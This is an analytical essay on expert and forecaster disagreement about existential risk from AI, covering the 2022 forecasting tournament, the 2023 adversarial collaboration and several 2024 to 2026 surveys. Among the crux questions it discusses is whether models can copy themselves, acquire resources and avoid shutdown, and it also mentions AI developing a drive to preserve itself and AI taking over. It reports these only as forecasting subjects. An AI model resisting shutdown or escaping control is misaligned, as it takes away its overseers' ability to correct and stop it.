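Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters did so by more. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tons in 2024, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

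Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. One reason may be that experts expected faster change in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat a rule that assumes nothing will change, or one that extends the current trend. Such rules do well on unlikely events that don't happen and on quantities that move slowly, and many questions were about one or the other.

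The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, though even the median did not beat extending the trend. Averaging helped again, this time on real forecasts. This result is not evidence that the discussion helped, because too few people made early forecasts on these questions to compare with the final median. Discussion has made short-range geopolitical forecasts more accurate elsewhere, so a gain here would not be surprising.

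The Institute also checked whether accuracy on the resolved questions was correlated with beliefs about long-run risk, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. These results give no reason to side with the superforecasters on extinction because of their track record, or with whichever participants were most accurate.

The AI results give some reason to take the experts more seriously. The experts had given each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters had. These factors would multiply to about 65 if the outcomes were independent, but they mostly reflect the general pace of progress in language models, so the combined evidence is probably closer to a single factor of three. That evidence also concerns the pace of AI, while the larger dispute was over what powerful AI would do. Superforecasters who assumed that human-level AI would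 exist by 2070 still put the probability of extinction at 1 percent.

More questions will be resolved in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and experts a 9 percent chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that human-level AI exists.

### What participants remember

Several participants later described the discussion as thin. These are anecdotes from people who chose to write about it, and each saw only a small part of the tournament.

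McCluskey thought the organizers had spread persuasion over too many questions, with 59 to discuss and at least 15 assigned to each participant. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few of the most important points, such as how suddenly AI might pass from human to superhuman ability. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. His main success at persuasion was with someone who doubted that an AI could understand causality. A participant on the other side of the debate complained in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that most of those worried about AI had only a surface knowledge of machine learning and had not engaged with serious critiques.

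In another participant's group, only about a third of the members joined the discussion. In a comment under the Institute's announcement, one forecaster recalls that his teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. A single early forecast on pandemics had taken him about 90 minutes. A commenter there notes that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

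Published estimates may have influenced participants' forecasts before any discussion. The background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them 5 percent. One participant, whose own estimate of extinction from AI was 22 percent, suspected that others saw Ord's 10 percent as the extreme opinion and did not want to exceed it. If so, the forecasts people made alone were less independent than they look. Anchoring can raise low estimates as well as lower high ones, so the direction of any error is unclear.

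### The record against each failure

The clearest example of unshared information going unused comes from an anonymous comment by a biology expert who took part. The expert thought advances in synthetic biology made a catastrophe more likely than superforecasters believed, but could not convince them, partly because the tournament's infohazard policy barred sharing information that could help someone cause harm. This was a hidden profile that participants could not safely solve by pooling what they knew. There may have been nothing comparable for AI, where most of the arguments were public. To find out, someone would have to go through the written reasons from the first stage, list the facts that only a few people mentioned, and check whether those facts changed anyone's mind later. The organizers' summary of the arguments does not do this, and Karger describes it as filtered through the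 research assistants who wrote it.

If talking in separate teams had polarized the superforecasters and experts, the gap between the two groups would have widened at that stage. The gap did not widen over the tournament as a whole. It could have widened on the separate teams and narrowed again on the mixed ones, but two large shifts would have had to cancel almost exactly. The groups disagreed nearly as much at the start as at the end, so discussion cannot have produced most of the disagreement.

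Selection probably explains some of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. About 42 percent of the experts, but only 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main dangers to humanity. Experts who had not thought much about extinction may also have been less willing to spend months on it. The median of 3 percent comes from the AI experts who took part, and a random sample of the field might well have given a different figure.

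Conformity should also have brought the two groups together, but it did not. It could still have happened within a team. The biology expert admits to having gone along with everyone else on the AI questions for lack of anything to contribute. That is reasonable for one person, but a median that includes many such people rests on fewer independent judgments than its sample size implies. Silence could do less damage here than in a meeting, because each participant submitted a written number.

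The tournament's best-documented failure is that strong proponents of AI risk misjudged their peers. Whether this distorted anyone's own forecast is a separate question.

### Is failing to converge a failure?

The study of students in Zurich showed that people who agree are not necessarily closer to the truth. If the superforecasters and experts had ended up at the same number, readers would have had good reason to ask whether one group had given in to the other.

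Rational people who start far apart can also stay far apart, like the two analysts judging Iraq's weapons. Evidence that both sides interpret the same way doesn't change the ratio between their odds. The experts' 3 percent means odds of about 1 to 32, and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent means odds of about 1 to 262, so the experts' odds are about eight times as high. If both sides hear an argument that they agree should triple the odds, the experts go to 8.5 percent and the superforecasters to 1.1 percent, and the experts' odds are still about eight times as high.

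But in this example both sides move, whereas in the tournament neither moved materially. I think this lack of movement needs explaining more than the lack of agreement does. Perhaps the participants had already heard the arguments, or the arguments on each side canceled out, in which case they did nothing wrong. If they had good reason to learn from one another but skimmed the messages, or noticed only what supported their views, they wasted information. The anecdotes suggest skimming and the journal article suggests selective attention, but neither is conclusive.

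The two medians, 0.38 and 3 percent, are almost eight times apart, so at least one was wrong by a factor of 2.8 or more, though nobody can say which. Combining them doesn't resolve the problem, because their ordinary mean is 1.7 percent and their geometric mean is 1.1 percent, more than a third lower. The organizers took the deadlock as a reason to study how people argue, and followed the tournament with a smaller, more closely managed debate about AI alone.

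## Skeptics and concerned experts in one study: the 2023 adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together, describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran one in April and May 2023 and reported it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Critics of the 2022 tournament had said that its participants had too many topics and too little contact with one another. This time 22 people discussed a single question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organizers defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

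### Two camps by design

The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, came from the tournament. They had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent and had a reputation for good reasoning and cooperation. For the 11 concerned participants, the organizers looked for people likely to put that chance above 10 percent. They started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

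The skeptics read essays on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended, and most of them attended question sessions with experts who worry about it. Everyone argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other camp, usually with a moderator. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates. Most of these questions would have an answer by 2030. The median skeptic worked 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant worked 31.

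| Estimates of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The skeptics' median rose while their mean fell, so the group did not clearly move in either direction. Five of them raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one changed a figure only to correct a typing error. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them.

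Much of that movement had little to do with the discussion. Three of the six, including one who went from 60 to 30 percent, said they moved because politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously after the recent release of OpenAI's GPT-4. A fourth cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth had moved some probability to scenarios in which AI takes over without causing a catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason.

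The mean of all 22 estimates fell from about 14.5 to 12.1 percent. The study had no comparison group that only followed the news, so it cannot show how much of this small drop the discussion caused.

### Whether they understood each other

The organizers considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the camps had never properly engaged with each other's arguments. To check this, they asked everyone at the end for the best arguments on both sides. Both camps described the case for low risk in similar terms, saying that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical. They also largely agreed on the case for high risk, which included rapid progress, the difficulty of controlling AI systems and the pressure on companies to hurry.

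Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the explanation. It also makes a hidden profile less likely, because the main arguments had reached both camps. But the organizers themselves judged how well the lists matched, and some participants complained that the other side misunderstood them. In the interview Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said people had spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project, and that he saw no evidence 1,000 hours would have brought agreement. Most of the concerned participants spent less than 50 hours, so the study was a weaker test of their willingness to listen than of the skeptics'.

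### Measuring a crux

Another explanation was that the camps expected different things to happen in the next few years. The participants and organizers collected about 250 ideas for cruxes. They turned 33 of them into questions that people answered in about ten minutes each, and spent about an hour on each of four questions.

For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The organizers then calculated what each person should believe if it did not happen, since the two possible future estimates, weighted by their chances, must average out to the present one. They scored the question by how much uncertainty the answer would remove. With $u$ for the present estimate of catastrophe, $c$ for the chance of the event, and $u_1$ and $u_0$ for the estimates if it does and does not happen, the value of information is

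$$H(u) - \left[c\,H(u_1) + (1-c)\,H(u_0)\right]$$

where $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is zero when someone is certain and largest at 50 percent. An infallible oracle would remove all the uncertainty and score $H(u)$, so the organizers express each question's value as a percentage of that.

Suppose a concerned participant's estimate is 25 percent, and she sees a 20 percent chance of an event that would lower it to 6.2 percent. If the event did not happen, her estimate would rise to 29.7 percent. The question of whether the event will happen scores only about 5 percent, which was typical of the best question for a concerned participant. A question can therefore score low and still have a real chance of changing someone's mind substantially.

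The organizers used a related measure of how much the answer to a question would reduce the disagreement between two people. The best question on this measure was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, no other question with an answer by 2030 was expected to reduce their disagreement more.

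The median pair were two participants with the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 percent and Yael at 22.9, a gap of 22.7 points. If the tests found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5 percent and Blake's would hardly change, so the gap would widen to 30.3 points. If they did not, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4 percent and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. Blake gave the finding a 15 percent chance and Yael 31.5, which the organizers combined into 22 percent. Weighted by that probability, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than the original. On the logarithmic scale Rosenberg and colleagues use to measure disagreement, the reduction is 5.35 percent.

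Even that one point depends on whose forecast of the tests is right. With Yael's 31.5 percent chance of an alarming result, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because she cannot expect the evidence to raise or lower her estimate on average. With Blake's 15 percent, it is 20.9 points. The two would therefore converge mainly if the tests showed nothing alarming and Yael became less worried.

A single question could resolve even a disagreement this large. The Forecasting Research Institute goes too far in suggesting that there is probably no such question because people would otherwise already disagree less. Rosenberg and colleagues themselves imagine two people who put the risk of catastrophe at 1 and 40 percent but agree that it is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They disagree only about the growth, so learning whether it happens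 would resolve nearly all of their disagreement. In the real study, the camps also disagreed about what each event would mean.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests find the dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Major powers at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
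| Experts accept a theoretical way to make AI pursue intended goals | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Median superforecaster puts extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |

These are group medians, each taken separately, so a row need not describe any one person. The conditional estimates are also unstable. Asked to suppose two events in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37 percent after about ten minutes' thought. After about an hour, the median was 17 percent, below the starting estimate. Concerned participants also often expected new AI policies to change their estimates very little, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of political attention to AI. If people predict their own reactions this badly,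 the 5 percent is a rough figure.

In October 2026, most of the questions still had more than three years to run. Such questions can come out "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. Early scoring will therefore count mostly events that happened, which favors whichever camp gave them higher chances. The two answers also differ in weight. On the camps' median forecasts, a "yes" from the dangerous-abilities tests would favor the concerned camp by a factor of 25, while a "no" would favor the skeptics by a factor of only 1.3. The Institute leaves open how much being right about 2030 should count in judging the risk by 2100.

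### The next thousand years

The third explanation was that the camps had different long-term expectations, and the evidence for this one was stronger. Both camps expected AI to outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent among skeptics and 88 percent among the concerned. But the median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among skeptics. Skeptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

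The organizers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a drop in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When a bad outcome first occurs | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in that time | 60% | 70% |

The concerned experts gave a median 40 percent chance of a bad outcome over a thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30 percent. The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to nearly 40 percent because medians for separate periods need not sum to the median for the whole span.

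This is a striking convergence after a 250-fold gap, but part of it comes from the wider definition. The median probability that AI would intentionally cause extinction before 2100 was 12 percent among the concerned experts and 0.02 percent among the skeptics. The skeptics were more worried about a large drop in well-being by 2100 because people misuse AI, at 4 percent against 2. The two groups' totals were similar partly because they feared different outcomes. Under a definition that required the death of 60 percent of humanity within five years, before 2100, the groups remained far apart, at 32 percent for the concerned experts and 1 percent for the skeptics.

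A reader of the Institute's summary also found it unclear whether the question about AI replacing humans covered, for example, people who gradually merge with machines or who follow the advice of AI systems that serve their interests.

Even a shared forecast would not always have settled the disagreement about risk. The organizers asked how likely it was that world economic growth would exceed 15 percent in at least one year before 2070. The median forecast was 43 percent in the concerned camp and 2 percent in the skeptical camp, and the two camps' ranges did not overlap. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would indicate greater risk, eight thought it would indicate less, and four saw no connection. Some saw it as evidence that people could control powerful AI, and others as evidence that dangerous AI was on its way.

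### Different starting points

The last explanation was that the disagreement goes beyond AI. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi described how this could work. Skeptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while the concerned list the things that must go right. If disaster takes five steps, each with a 30 percent chance, the risk is 0.24 percent. If safety takes five steps, each with an 80 percent chance, the chance of survival is 33 percent. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and each side can think its own list is the natural one.

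The skeptics also tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned experts thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Karger said in his interview that he found significant evidence for both explanations of the disagreement, long-term expectations and differences in worldview. The evidence on worldview is weaker because the organizers inferred worldview from how people argued about AI and did not measure it on other subjects. Karger would like to ask both camps how close the world came to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. If they also split on that question, the worldview explanation would gain considerable support.

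### When one's own peers change their minds

For each camp, the most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put extinction from AI at 5 percent or more. The concerned participants' question was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would say their estimate of the risk had halved. The first question provided the median skeptic with only 1.15 percent of the information an oracle could, and the second provided the median concerned participant with 2.43 percent.

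There was little trust between the camps. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about safety researchers would not have changed their estimates at all. One of them said that these researchers had failed to convince the skeptics so far, so a change of mind among them might not mean much. The concerned would have given a little weight to the superforecasters, whose change of mind was worth 0.43 percent to them. The question about the researchers was also the one most likely to widen the disagreement between the camps, because the concerned would react to either answer, while most skeptics would not react at all.

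People may defer to their peers because they want to conform, or because they trust their peers' judgment and assume that a change of mind means important evidence has come to light. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely but leave it to future work to distinguish the two.

The forecasts cannot show whether participants would be copying others or reasoning the same way. A concerned participant with the alias Riley would have gone from 30 to 15 percent if the researchers halved their estimates. Someone who simply copied the researchers would do that, but so would someone who reasons as they do and expects the same evidence to be convincing. Nine of the 11 skeptics were themselves superforecasters from the tournament. If the median superforecaster had reached 5 percent, many of the nine would probably have moved too, so the skeptics' question partly assumes the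 change of mind it was meant to measure.

A better test would not rely on peers to convey new evidence. Organizers could describe the evidence in full and ask participants for two estimates, first supposing that their peers had changed their minds over it and then supposing that they had not. Participants who value their peers only as a source of new evidence should give nearly the same answer both times. This would work best with evidence that participants can judge for themselves, because it is sensible to rely on a specialist for evidence they can't.

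Organizers could also vary how the peers came to change their minds. Three researchers who each ran a separate experiment offer more evidence than three who read the same essay, and participants who care about evidence should respond to that difference more than those who want to conform. To find out whether participants fear standing apart, organizers could have half of them answer in front of their peers and the other half answer anonymously.

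If people trust their peers' evidence, showing them the evidence directly should change their estimates. But if they defer to their peers, an opponent's argument may have no effect until others in their own camp change their estimates. For example, if each of 11 people will change their estimate only after three others have, nobody will change, even if all 11 privately find the same argument convincing.

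### What the recruitment allows

Karger said this sample accentuated the disagreement seen in the tournament. The initial 250-fold gap is therefore a selection effect and does not show how AI researchers in general are divided.

The recruitment probably also limited how much participants changed their views. The skeptics had already argued about extinction for months in 2022. The concerned participants were recommended for their ability to present the case for worry clearly, so most had probably made it many times. People who have heard the main objections and kept their views are hard to persuade, and undecided people might have changed their views much more.

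Recruiting the concerned experts through the funder and the effective altruism community made sense because critics had said the tournament lacked strong advocates for the view that AI is dangerous. It made the study a fair test of whether such advocates could persuade skeptics. But these 11 people came from overlapping circles and may have learned from the same sources, which would make their median less informative than that of 11 strangers. The same concern applies to the skeptics, who also came from one pool.

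Nobody knows the true risk, so the study cannot show whether discussion made the estimates more or less accurate than the average of the initial estimates. Nobody recorded what each participant knew at the start either, although the matching lists of arguments suggest that most of each side's main arguments were heard. The study does show that committed opponents can learn each other's arguments well and still hardly change their estimates.

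This may be normal for adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when scholars who had taken part in them were asked whether either side had shifted its beliefs, about 34 percent described some change, 24 percent described none, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. Some of these scholars said their joint studies had shown when each side's theory holds. Participants in the AI project could only argue about what such results would mean, and most of their own results are not due until 2030.

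## Like-minded communities that estimate AI risk: two surveys of 2026

The organizers of the adversarial collaboration deliberately recruited people who disagreed. People who estimate the risk from AI usually spend more time with others who already take it seriously, and critics suspect that this pushes their estimates up. Two surveys from early 2026 give figures for like-minded groups. In February, leaders of the field answered questions before a meeting, and in March, an audience gave estimates before and after a public talk.

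### Leaders at the Summit on Existential Security

The Summit on Existential Security is a small gathering for people who lead work on existential risk. Before the 2026 summit, the organizers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and 59 people agreed to let them publish their answers. The median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. Half of the answers lay between 14 and 50 percent, and they ranged from 5 to 95 percent overall.

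The question did not mention AI, so the 25 percent is not strictly a p(doom), and at least one respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Respondents also read "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count it as disempowerment if people deliberately handed control to a successor species that shared many of their values.

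The median respondent saw a 50 percent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2033, which the organizers defined as AI able to automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. People who expected it sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25. When asked where the community should direct more resources, 43 of the 59 wanted more effort to prevent people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state.

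One reader objected that the organizers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, told them to read memos by its prominent members, polled them, and then presented the result as the views of the field's leaders. The reader guessed that this cluster made up about 30 percent of thinking on the subject. An organizer accepted that the group was selected but doubted that the memos had much influence, because attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were prominent and many attendees had probably answered the poll before reading any. The complaint about the memos mainly concerned the priority given to seizures of power, which several memos had argued for, and the 25 percent less so.

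Other readers thought the summit might have underrepresented groups such as academic machine learning researchers, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for very high estimates. A broader guest list might therefore have added very high estimates as well as low ones.

Selection can produce figures like the summit's even if nobody influences anybody. If people who are more worried about the risk from AI are more likely to make a career of it, those who do will be more worried on average than everyone who considered the risk.

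| Estimate of the risk | People | Share who make a career of it | Number who do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 0.5% | 3 |
| 5% | 250 | 4% | 10 |
| 25% | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| 60% | 50 | 40% | 20 |

The thousand have a median estimate of 1 percent and a mean of 7.4 percent. The 53 who make a career of it have a median of 25 percent and a mean of 33 percent, almost the same as the summit's respondents. These numbers are invented, so they show only that selection alone could produce estimates like the summit's. The summit's lowest estimate does suggest that selection played a part. It was 5 percent, while the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave 3 percent for extinction from AI, though the tournament's question was narrower.

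Attendees answered before they met, and the published results include no second round, so the data don't show how discussion at the summit affected anyone's estimate.

### An evening at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the same people twice. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. On March 11, 2026, Soares summarized the book's argument at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers. For example, he asked whether language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

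Before and after the event, audience members anonymously estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times.

The median answer rose from the 40–60 range to the 60–80 range, and Kestin and Soares report the midpoint of the higher range, 70 percent, as the median afterwards. The mean, also calculated from midpoints, rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. In the middle of the scale, a median calculated this way can only change in steps of 20 points, and it does so as soon as the middle answer moves into another range. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

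Kestin and Soares calculate a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for this shift, comparing a 29-to-6 split among the people who moved with an even split. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the ratio does not show whether the audience moved closer to the truth or what moved them.

| Self-described familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change, in points |
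|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Two of the ten self-described experts changed theirs, and both lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but they acknowledge that two people are weak evidence.

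The rise isn't an example of group polarization, because the audience did not deliberate. People listened to a speaker and an interviewer, and didn't have to exchange estimates or agree on a figure. The talk wasn't a neutral briefing either, since only one of the two people on stage was there to argue a case. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and they acknowledge that people who have just heard such a talk may feel pressure to report a higher number, even anonymously.

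They also found that people who changed their estimates tended to become more confident, which they take as a sign that the audience was updating its beliefs. But groups in the experiments on discussion became more confident whether or not they were right, so we can't tell from a rise in confidence whether people learned something or were talked into it.

Before the event, people who knew the arguments well gave estimates no higher than the newcomers'. If the arguments permanently raised the estimates of everyone who heard them, people who had heard them years ago should have given higher estimates than newcomers. The effect may fade, or people may later come across good counterarguments. Newcomers who attend an event about a book with this title may also be unusually worried already. Kestin and Soares did not survey the audience again later, so their data cannot show which explanation is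 correct.

### AI researchers at large

Both groups gave far higher estimates than AI researchers in general. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which asked it without the assumption about unimpeded companies. The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median estimate of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent.

That survey may also have a selection effect. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 people invited but declined because he thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If people who object to the questions decline, as he did, the published estimates will be too high. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, answered but later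 regretted it because the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most researchers consider the risk a concern and that at least one survey should ask them.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 experts responded. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that people can always turn it off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

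Many of the experts knew little about the arguments for worrying about AI. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. Those who knew more were less likely to dismiss the risk. Fifteen percent of participants familiar with "scalable oversight", methods for supervising systems more capable than people, agreed that we can always just turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field concludes that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

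Field's data also fit the opposite explanation, that people who already worry about AI read more about it. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of only 0.23 with rejecting the claim that risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. Some of that correlation probably comes from the safety researchers in the sample, who are both familiar with the terms and worried. Field also randomly assigned participants to read one of three warnings about technology or a news article that did not mention existential risk. Their opinions hardly moved, and he could not show that any of the readings had an effect. Reading a short excerpt is a weak test, but it is the only randomized one here, and it gives little support to the idea that unfamiliarity keeps experts skeptical.

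For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London surveyed AI researchers in June and July 2024 and received 4,260 usable responses. Only 3 percent of answers to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" named existential risk, while 11 percent named malicious use, 10 percent misuse and 9 percent misinformation. The team argues that researchers see AI as a more normal technology than public debate suggests.

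### Why the numbers are not comparable

The figures of 25, 70, 5 and 3 percent from these surveys are answers to different questions, though they all seem to measure how worried people are about AI.

| Who answered | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 59 summit attendees, 2026 | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | Median 25% |
| 89 people at Harvard, 2026 | Probability that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment, at any time, if companies proceed unimpeded | Median 70% after the event |
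| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, without the assumption about companies | Median 5% |
| Field's experts | Whether catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% agreed |
| O'Donovan and colleagues' researchers, 2024 | Their one greatest worry about AI | 3% named existential risk |

The 3 percent is the share of researchers who named extinction as their greatest worry, and the 5 percent is the median estimate of its probability. A researcher who puts extinction at 10 percent but thinks a flood of misinformation is nearly certain could name misinformation. Another who puts extinction at 1 percent could still name extinction, because nothing else would be as bad. The 3 percent is therefore compatible with a median estimate of 5 percent, or with a much lower or higher one.

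The 3 percent figure for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It put 4 percent of answers in a category for alignment and control, 2 percent in one for advanced AI and 1 percent in one for disempowerment. An answer could fall into up to three categories, so the four categories together cover at most about 10 percent of answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it involved subjective judgment and that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story".

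O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all. They argue that surveys like the 2023 one treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that a single number hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. An open question avoids this, but its answers cannot show how likely researchers think a catastrophe is. The answers are also dated, because the researchers gave them in 2023 and 2024, before nearly two years of rapid progress in AI.

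### The echo-chamber charge

Communities worried about AI could inflate their risk estimates without anyone being dishonest. Philip Trammell described one way this could happen in an essay shared on the forum LessWrong (Noosphere89, 2025, *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*). People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim. Those who find the arguments weak leave, while those who find them strong stay for a second round, and so on. How strong an argument seems to someone is its true strength plus a random error.

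Suppose a case has five steps, each step convinces 60 percent of the people who hear it, and anyone who rejects a step stops listening. Of 1,000 people, 600 accept the first step, 360 the second, 216 the third, 130 the fourth and 78 the fifth. Believers can truthfully say that most of the 130 people who heard the whole case accept it, but if all 1,000 had heard it, only about 8 percent would have accepted every step. Believers can also answer each skeptic with some confidence, because each one rejected a step that most listeners accepted, including everyone who went further.

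Trammell's mechanism works the same way for true and false claims. LessWrong user 1a3orn added that a movement may even benefit from a bad argument early on, because it drives away the people most likely to find fault with later arguments.

Other critics, some within the community, describe how its social life could add to this. People who reject the arguments usually move on and have little reason to write down why, so newcomers find more written for the arguments than against them. Those who feel the danger most strongly join the field and rise to set research agendas and award grants, and the next newcomers adopt their outlook. Newcomers may also defer to respected figures. If ten of them adopt one researcher's estimate of 25 percent, a survey will include eleven estimates based on one person's judgment.

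### Replies to the charge

One reply is that people inside the community may know more. Raemon, another LessWrong user, had long hesitated to accept the arguments because a clever case can persuade without being true. Raemon's mind changed over four years, partly from reading the critics, who did not seem to understand or address the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad replies count in an argument's favor but thought the selection effect was so strong and hard to remove that arguments could provide only limited evidence. The same effect could also have shaped Raemon's judgment of the critics, since someone who found the early steps convincing will tend to find objections to them weak.

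The 2022 tournament gives this reply only limited support. Its experts underestimated recent AI progress by less than the superforecasters did, but participants' near-term accuracy was unrelated to their beliefs about long-run risk.

Another reply is that selection affects skeptics too. Someone who comes to believe that AI could kill everyone may leave ordinary AI research for safety work, or never start building AI. Kestin and Soares mention career selection as a reason why AI researchers' estimates might be too low. The argument is correct in principle, but selection distorts a small community much more than the large population it draws on. If the 53 most committed people in the example above left the group of 1,000, its mean estimate would fall only from 7.4 to 5.9 percent.

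Incentives could have a larger effect, because they act on everyone in a company. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who worked in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. Their employers make money by selling AI, and people tend to avoid concluding that their work is dangerous. Safety researchers have the opposite incentive, since their jobs and standing depend on the risk being real. Some of them answer that nobody looking for wealth or status would choose their field. That is a fair point about why people enter the field, but it is less convincing about what they are willing to conclude after ten years in it. It is also harder to tell what people at AI companies believe when worried employees, and possibly calm ones, stay silent.

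### Selection, persuasion or better evidence

A community's estimates of AI risk could be high because people who already worry about it are more likely to join, because members talk one another into worry, or because members learn something that outsiders do not know, and these explanations predict different things.

| Explanation | People's estimates when they join | Effect of hearing the case for worry | Forecasts that can be checked |
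|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Already high | Small | No better than outsiders' |
| Persuasion in discussion | Similar to outsiders' | Large, but an equally skilled opponent could reverse it | No better than outsiders' |
| Better evidence | Similar to outsiders' | Large, and it survives good counterarguments | Better than outsiders' |

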